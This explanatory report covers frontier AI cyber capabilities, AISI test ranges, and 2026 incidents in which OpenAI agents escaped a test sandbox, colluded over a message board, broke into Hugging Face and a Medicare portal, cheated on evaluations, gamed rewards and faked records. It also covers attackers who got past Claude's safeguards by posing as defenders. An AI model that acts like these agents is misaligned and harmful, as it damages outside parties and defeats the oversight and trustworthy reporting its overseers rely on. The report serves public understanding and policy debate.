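# AI models with powerful cyber capabilities: who should control them, and is society prepared?

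## What are AI models with powerful cyber capabilities, and why is their control disputed?

Some general-purpose AI models can find unknown flaws in software, work out how to exploit them, and break into computer networks with little or no human help. These are frontier models, the most capable of their time, and they also write code and answer questions for ordinary customers. The most relevant to this report are the Claude models from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI, both American companies.

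"Critical" is the highest rating for cyber capability in OpenAI's risk rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model had reached this level. In November, it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

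Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software, and all software has flaws. An AI model that can find these flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. Companies, governments and outside critics disagree about who should be allowed to use the strongest models, and about who has the right to decide.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In a hypothetical but typical case, a hospital uses a file-transfer program to exchange scans and laboratory results with other clinics. The program reads the name of each incoming file and stores the file in an uploads folder. Its programmers overlooked that certain characters in a file's name make the program store it outside that folder, in a place where the server runs any file it finds. An outsider who knows this can send the hospital a small program with such a name, and the server will run it. The programmers' mistake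 is a vulnerability, or "flaw" for short, which is a defect in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do.

Few people have the skill to notice a flaw like this one, so it can sit in a program for years. Automated testing tools feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes, but this flaw doesn't cause a crash. A frontier model can read the code much as a specialist would, identify the file-name check as a possible weakness, send a test file and check where it ends up. It can then do the same with other programs. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, gives a real example. The model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.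 A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day.

To break into the hospital's server, an attacker who knows about the flaw still needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. Here the attacker would have to discover which folder the server runs programs from, get past the hospital's other protections, and perhaps combine the flaw with a second one to turn limited access into full control of the machine. This has always been slow, expert work. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis of Mythos Preview, says that only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities have ever been exploited. It says the main change is at this step, because a model may be able to produce the exploit within minutes or hours of finding the flaw. If most flaws went unused in large part because skilled labour was scarce, the low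 percentage offers little reassurance about the future.

The exploit puts the attacker on one server, and the patient records are probably somewhere else. The attacker still has to map the network, collect passwords, try them on other machines and copy the data out. An attacker can give this work to an agent, which is an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps to reach a goal, with a person checking in now and then or not at all. In the case Anthropic describes in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the human operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The AI also sometimes made up information, including passwords, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

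If an honest researcher finds the hospital's flaw first, the researcher tells the maker of the file-transfer program privately and publishes the details only after a fix exists or a deadline has passed. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, keeps the flaw from attackers while the maker works on a fix, and the deadline gives the maker a reason to finish. A model can write the report and attach a demonstration, but it can also produce far more reports than a small maker has people to read. Anthropic followed this practice for the flaws that Mythos Preview found. For many of those still without a fix, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that will let the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

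The maker then writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In the hospital's case, this may be a few lines that reject the dangerous file names, and a model can propose them and check that nothing else breaks. But the patch protects only systems that install it. The hospital's technicians have to learn that it exists, make sure the scanners still work with the new version, and find an hour when the server can be down. Just Security describes a lag of weeks to months between a patch's release and its installation, and notes that some older systems have no patches available. A model helps less with installation, because much of the delay comes from staffing, money and the need to keep the hospital open at all hours. Here, "repair" means the whole process, from finding the flaw to having the patch in place on the systems in use.

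### The same work for attack and defence

The researcher and the attacker did the same things until the researcher reported the flaw privately. Both read the code, suspected the file-name check and sent a test file. The researcher may well have written an exploit too, since a software maker with many reports to review wants proof that a flaw is real. The two differ in whether they had permission and in what they did with the result, and neither difference is visible in the code. People call cyber capability "dual use" because of this overlap.

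An honest request and a criminal one can read exactly alike, so it is hard to make a model help only one side. According to Anthropic, the attackers in the espionage campaign exploited this by telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, and by cutting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also found attackers using agent software originally built for red teaming, that is, mock attacks with the target's consent.

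AI does not necessarily help attackers and defenders equally. Defenders have to get a fix installed on every system, while an attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't installed it yet. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

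### Why developers cannot simply leave the skill out

It is hard to build a model that is good at everything except hacking, because hacking skill can emerge from general improvements in areas such as code and reasoning. Anthropic says Mythos Preview gained its abilities this way, without explicit training for them, although *The Mythos Breakthrough*, a briefing from the think tank American Action Forum, describes Mythos as "built for finding vulnerabilities". The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, sees the same pattern across the field, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The pattern fits the hospital example, since a model that cannot identify how a file name escapes its folder is also a worse programmer, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for.

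So developers mostly leave cyber skills in their models and try to prevent harmful use, or harmful actions by the models themselves, with safeguards such as training, filters, monitoring and account checks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of how well training works. OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model past its training. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. Because the test prompts are deliberately hostile, this figure doesn't show how often ordinary users get dangerous help. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers higher-risk more closely and applies stricter limits to them.

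Strict filters also block honest researchers. One answer is to restrict access by offering a model, or its strongest cyber functions, only to vetted users. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access with fewer automatic blocks.

Safeguards of this kind depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system. Users can train away the model's refusals, and they have no account that a company could monitor or close. In tests published in 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber skill as closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent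 jumps.

### Three risks, and three things to control

People who want tighter control over these models are often worried about different things.

The most familiar worry is that people will misuse these models, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service using one to attack a hospital. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what such attackers want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. AI also lowers the skill they need, which could enable attacks by people who previously lacked the ability.

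An agent can also cause harm when everyone who runs it means well, by breaking into systems it wasn't authorised to touch while carrying out a legitimate task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company on their own, which some observers saw as a "warning shot", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). In a routine cyber test at AISI, agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Vetting users does little to prevent such incidents, because the people running these agents were about as well vetted as anyone could be.

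Much of the dispute over control arises because restricting access to a model helps prevent misuse but also concentrates power in whoever holds it. A company or state with the best model can repair its own systems first and may know about the flaws in everyone else's. Just Security expects that hospitals, schools and utilities without the money for strong defences may move to services from the few large companies with early access. This could make them safer but would also make them dependent on those companies. American Action Forum reports that critics say limiting a model to a handful of mostly American firms leaves everyone else's systems exposed.

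There is also more than one thing to control. Rules for the model itself can cover whether a company trains it, how well the company guards the parameters against theft, and whether it publishes them. Rules on access can give the strongest version to the maker of the file-transfer program but not to a stranger with a new account. Rules can also apply to the systems that a model could attack. The hospital can install patches within days and keep its file server separate from its patient records, which protects it against any attacker, including one with an open-weight model or no AI at all. But this work is slow and expensive, and it has to be done at a great many hospitals. Limits on access and work on systems depend on each other, because restricting release, in Just Security's view, "only buys time", and the value of that time depends on how much repair is done before it runs out.

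### Timeline

- 13 November 2025: Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign in which, by its assessment, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations.
- April 2026: AISI reports that Mythos Preview is the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small company network.
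- June 2026: A US government export order interrupts access to Anthropic's newly released Fable and Mythos models.
- July 2026: OpenAI says that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).
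- 24 November 2026: The NCSC reports a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin.
- 1 December 2026: AISI reports, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both models broke into its hardest simulated network with their cyber safeguards off.

### Two questions

Some people doubt that these models are as dangerous as their makers suggest. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarised one sceptical argument, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch led to no catastrophe. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech that the risk comes from old vulnerabilities which people "tolerated for far too long" and which attackers can now find and use at scale, and that AI had not created new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks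 in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If Horne is right, the security of the hospital's server matters at least as much as the model's abilities. In *Claude Mythos*, the legal scholar Marcelo Crespo asks whether institutions are ready to govern such systems before companies deploy them widely.

Two questions remain. The first is who should decide how these models are released and used, which could be the companies that build them, the governments that can give those companies orders, or a new body. The second is whether software, essential services and public institutions can cope with what the models can already do.

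## What have tests shown these models can do?

Both questions depend on how capable the models are. Most of the public evidence comes from AISI, which has tracked cyber skills since 2023 and has had to keep building harder tests as the old ones became too easy.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

The simpler kind of test is a puzzle called a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a small target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to get it. Scoring is easy, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could solve any at the top level, "expert". A year later Claude Mythos Preview solved expert puzzles 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

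A puzzle tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. To study a whole attack safely, testers use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. They give the model a goal, and it has to make its own plan and recover when something fails, so a range tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network, which the model can already access at the start. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the takeover.

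OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. According to gentic.news's report on AISI's results, it finished 2 of 10 runs and solved 71.4 percent of the expert puzzles, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. These results are too close to rank the two models. A difference of one success in ten runs could easily be due to chance, and AISI's two puzzle scores for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 points separating the models.

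AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a range centred on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. A safety assessment can therefore go out of date when a model has a newer checkpoint, even if its name stays the same.

The online wiki *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* reports that each attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about £65 in tests from March 2026. It also reports that the best models got six times as far as those of 18 months earlier.

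### How fast the scores are rising

AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means it would grow almost threefold in a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

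Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups get similar numbers. METR, a research non-profit, finds that horizons for software engineering have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024. Lyptus measured horizons at a 50 percent success rate and AISI at 80 percent, so the horizons aren't comparable, even if the growth rates roughly are.

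The measure is least reliable for the newest models. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and none takes longer than twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, under a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that the model reads or writes). Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit to compare old and new models, and accepts that the results understate what a model could do with more tokens.

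### Zero Energy

AISI needed a test that would stay hard for a while, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build the test, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. A model had to discover its own way through the network, because AISI had not planted a weak route for models to find, as it had in The Last Ones.

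The defences described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), an account of AISI's technical report, were ordinary good practice. The company's office, management and research systems sit in separate parts of the network. Administrators have a dedicated machine for sensitive work, the computers sign or encrypt the traffic between them, and automatic protection software watches for malicious activity. AISI gave each model no login credentials and a single instruction, to gain administrative control of the research systems.

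AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how human attackers would have done.

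The median cost of a successful attack fell by about 60 percent between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. These costs cover only the use of the model, but a small criminal group could afford an attack even if the full cost were several times higher.

AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

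Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all twelve runs took place on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks, which may lack whatever weakness the model found in this one.

### Which limits overstate the danger, and which understate it

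AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The results therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cyber help. OpenAI also gives approved security professionals a more permissive version, with monitoring. A test with safeguards on would understate what someone could do after getting around them or stealing the model's parameters.

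The lack of human defenders is probably the most important limit. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no security team was watching for alarms, shutting down accounts or cutting machines off from the network. The test therefore can't show whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access once someone noticed it. There is some reason to think it would struggle. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tests frontier models, gave GPT-6 Astra 52 percent on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve researching and exploiting vulnerabilities, the score rose from 85 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra. Evasion, which Zero Energy left out, barely improved between Sol, which failed the range every time, and Astra, which solved it every time.

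That is more reassuring for a large bank with a security team on duty all night than for a small clinic without one. Responding to the result, the British agency NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

A misconfigured part of the network also made the test easier by giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. Every run used the same range, so repeating the test couldn't show whether the models would have got in without this help. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same extra access and still failed every time, which suggests that the error doesn't explain the difference between the models. But because of the error, Zero Energy is better evidence of what a model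 can do inside a network than of whether it can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Two smaller simplifications may also have made Zero Energy easier to attack. AISI turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But many real organisations are further behind on updates, so the missing updates may not have made Zero Energy an easier target than a typical organisation.

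The Zero Energy network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A model therefore had less to search through, but also fewer weak spots to find. Zorz notes AISI's own remark that a network without any cloud services is unusual today, which makes it hard to tell from the result whether real companies' networks would be easier or harder to attack.

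Other limits make the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access or human helper, and better supporting software or a person steering the agent at difficult moments might have improved the results. Computing budgets also matter a great deal. In its earlier ranges, AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per run, and they were still making progress when the budget ran out. AISI found in a separate study that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the field appears to move. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded where it failed with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI therefore advises reading the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

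In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as the testers intended, for example by finding an answer they forgot to remove. If nobody notices, the score overstates the skill being tested. But looking for an easier way around a test is a habit that would also help a model in a real attack, where there are no rules to follow. In a range without a planted route, cheating is hard to distinguish from success anyway, because the task is to find a way in that the builders didn't plan. Testers now have to read through what an agent did before they can trust its score. Some agents have also left their test environments and reached real systems.

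### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Cyber ranges test many skills at once. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, separated two that matter for policy, finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and reached different conclusions about them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to the review, some people had seen no difference between the two because some early comparisons used an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview and several tests were too easy to distinguish the models.

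Finding flaws was harder to judge, because the best models had already come close to the maximum score on every good test. Epoch AI looked instead at the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had published. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. This rise may not reflect a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free model use to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

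Later results strengthen the verdict on exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol is another very large leap in Epoch AI's updated index. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which asks models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A perfect score mostly shows that the test can no longer measure improvement. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, which is still a lot of working exploits. Older flaws may be easier because descriptions of them, or even working exploits, were in the model's training data. The lower score is therefore a better guide to how the model would handle a flaw that has just become public.

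The conclusion about finding flaws has changed less, though the totals kept rising. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the same 21 organisations published around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Martin reported that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched over a thousand in October. These totals have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because they rise with spending as well as with the models' skill.

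Tests on real software provide stronger evidence. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, and that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones. AISI used frontier models on a copy of its own research platform and found a previously unnoticed mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. There is now little doubt that these models find real, unknown flaws, but it is still unclear how much better each new model is at this for the same money.

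The consultancy Booz Allen got a contrasting result when it tested nine frontier models on a real flaw, new to them, in a large software library. All nine scored zero, although they did almost perfectly on flaws that the testers had planted. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that one model analysed the right component and still failed. The test covered only one real flaw, so it doesn't refute Irregular's findings, and both results could hold if models find many flaws and miss many others. Missed flaws matter less to an attacker, who needs to find only one, than to a software maker, who can't take a model's failure to find anything as proof that the code is safe.

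## What harm have they done so far, and who answers for it?

The damage from known cases so far is modest compared with what test results suggest is possible. In some cases, people used AI models to attack others, and those people are the culprits. In the rest, AI agents attacked outsiders although nobody had asked them to, so there is no culprit in the ordinary sense.

### Attacks by people who used AI

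The most detailed public account of misuse is still Anthropic's, of an espionage campaign it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it two months later. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and warning affected organisations.

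Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, trying stolen passwords and sorting data, which it did at several operations per second. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person needed only two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack. The attackers still picked the targets and decided what to steal, so the estimate measures only how much labour they saved. They lost some of that saving because they had to check for made-up results and for public information that Claude presented as an important discovery.

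Outsiders can't verify much of this, since Anthropic saw only what happened in Claude and did not name the victims. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by two University of Surrey academics (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), reports that independent analysts were unimpressed by the attackers' tools, which were mostly open source. The analysts saw the volume of work and the way the group organised it as new.

For 2026 the evidence on criminals and states is thinner. The NCSC has reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but a reliable count would be hard to make. Victims usually see the intrusion but not the tool behind it. AI companies can see only what happens on their own accounts, and attackers who use open-weight models don't need one.

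Woodward and Rogoyski argue that basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions. In the campaigns seen so far, attackers got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. They think AI makes such gaps easier to exploit at scale but doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound. The November 2025 analysis they cite for this predates Mythos Preview and both Astra models, so it is weak evidence about what the newest models make possible. It may still be right about most criminals, because attackers who can log in with a default password don't need a zero-day.

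### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used both exposed passwords and zero-days. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, where an agent has to write a working exploit for a given flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with their cyber safeguards off. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks were impossible by mistake, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents given an impossible task often looked for a way to cheat.

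About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

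The agents gained nothing by leaving OpenAI's network. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they held back because they expected a second check on how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully from inside the network.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from their first foothold to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents also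 misused an account at another company, and on 19 July they took over parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked much of the work. It then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent all this. The dates come mostly from its own report:

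- Around 26 May: An internal team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that there is no need to stop the run.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the internal software service. They take it offline, and the next day they report the flaw to its maker, JFrog.
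- 7 July: OpenAI restarts its cyber tests.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again, by exploiting a different flaw that nobody knew about.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data.
- 20 July: While investigating a new alarm, OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible.
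- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its role in the incident but disclosed it quickly, a day later. By the time it recognised its role, nine days had passed since its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face had contained the attack, and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

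METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR said it had disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. One reader, commenting on the online forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, complained that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. METR's three investigators also had only six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Agents had also faked some of the records, in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though METR found only small experiments of this kind. The account of the agents' motives is therefore less reliable than the counts of agents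 and messages, which are fairly solid.

### The Medicare portal and AISI's own tests

In June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, lists foreign government health databases among the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered.

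The delay is the most worrying part of this case, because a government that doesn't know about a breach can't check which records were read or fix the security gap before someone hostile finds it. The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, since the company and others identified several similar attacks only after July.

On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The activity had started on 25 July and occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, which used several models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Cyber Daily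 reported that AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing the activity and published its findings on 4 August.

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected such incidents were a stunt to show off the power of developers' new tools. That is hard to reconcile with the AISI case, in which a government body with no model to sell had to admit an embarrassing mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies and not just OpenAI. Most are probably much less serious than a break-in.

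### Poor containment or a badly behaved model?

Much of the press coverage described OpenAI's models as having "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski think this description is unhelpful, because it shifts attention from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed their operators' instructions to find complicated ways through a computer system, and the operators had not reliably enforced any limits. If so, the remedy would be better containment, which any organisation can practise on its own network.

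The AISI incident fits this reading well. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. A human contractor with the same vague brief might also overstep, although most would know without being told that they shouldn't attack strangers.

It fits the Hugging Face case less well. OpenAI's instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 percent of those already established on the message board quickly joined in. They reasoned that the results would help the other agents. At least one agent refused after concluding that the activity was malicious, which suggests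 that the others could have refused too.

OpenAI's own findings support the argument that this was a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not behave as its developers and users intended. The company had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. When it reviewed the training records, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to rebuild a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received full credit. Such rewards make a model more likely to cheat again, and OpenAI found that this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

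OpenAI reports that, in early experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The version of a model that customers use may therefore be much safer than the version in the laboratory. But much of the good behaviour seems to come from those instructions and software, which testers routinely remove and a thief who stole the model could leave out.

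Both readings seem correct to me, but they explain different steps. Bad alignment explains why the agents tried to break into other people's systems, and bad containment explains why OpenAI's agents were able to.

 Neither reading clears OpenAI, because the company both trained the model and built the network that was supposed to hold it.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Fifteen other states had sent the company a letter demanding answers in August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama had followed with a subpoena.

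One of California's two claims rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show fraud under this law, the state must prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone meant to deceive. Bonta points to OpenAI's assurances that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that OpenAI told the public of only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

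The other claim, public nuisance, looks harder to prove. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share, but the main known victim is one company. The California Attorney General argues that a future loss of control could threaten almost any service that depends on a computer or the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI could answer that this is a possible future harm and that it has since tightened its controls.

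Much of the dispute will probably be about whether the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Bonta alleges. His best evidence is OpenAI's own chronology, in which staff found that agents had taken over an internal service on 5 July and the company resumed testing two days later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In its defence, it had closed the first gap before it resumed testing, and the agents then used a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that flaw, but it had much more reason to expect that agents which had just broken out would try again.

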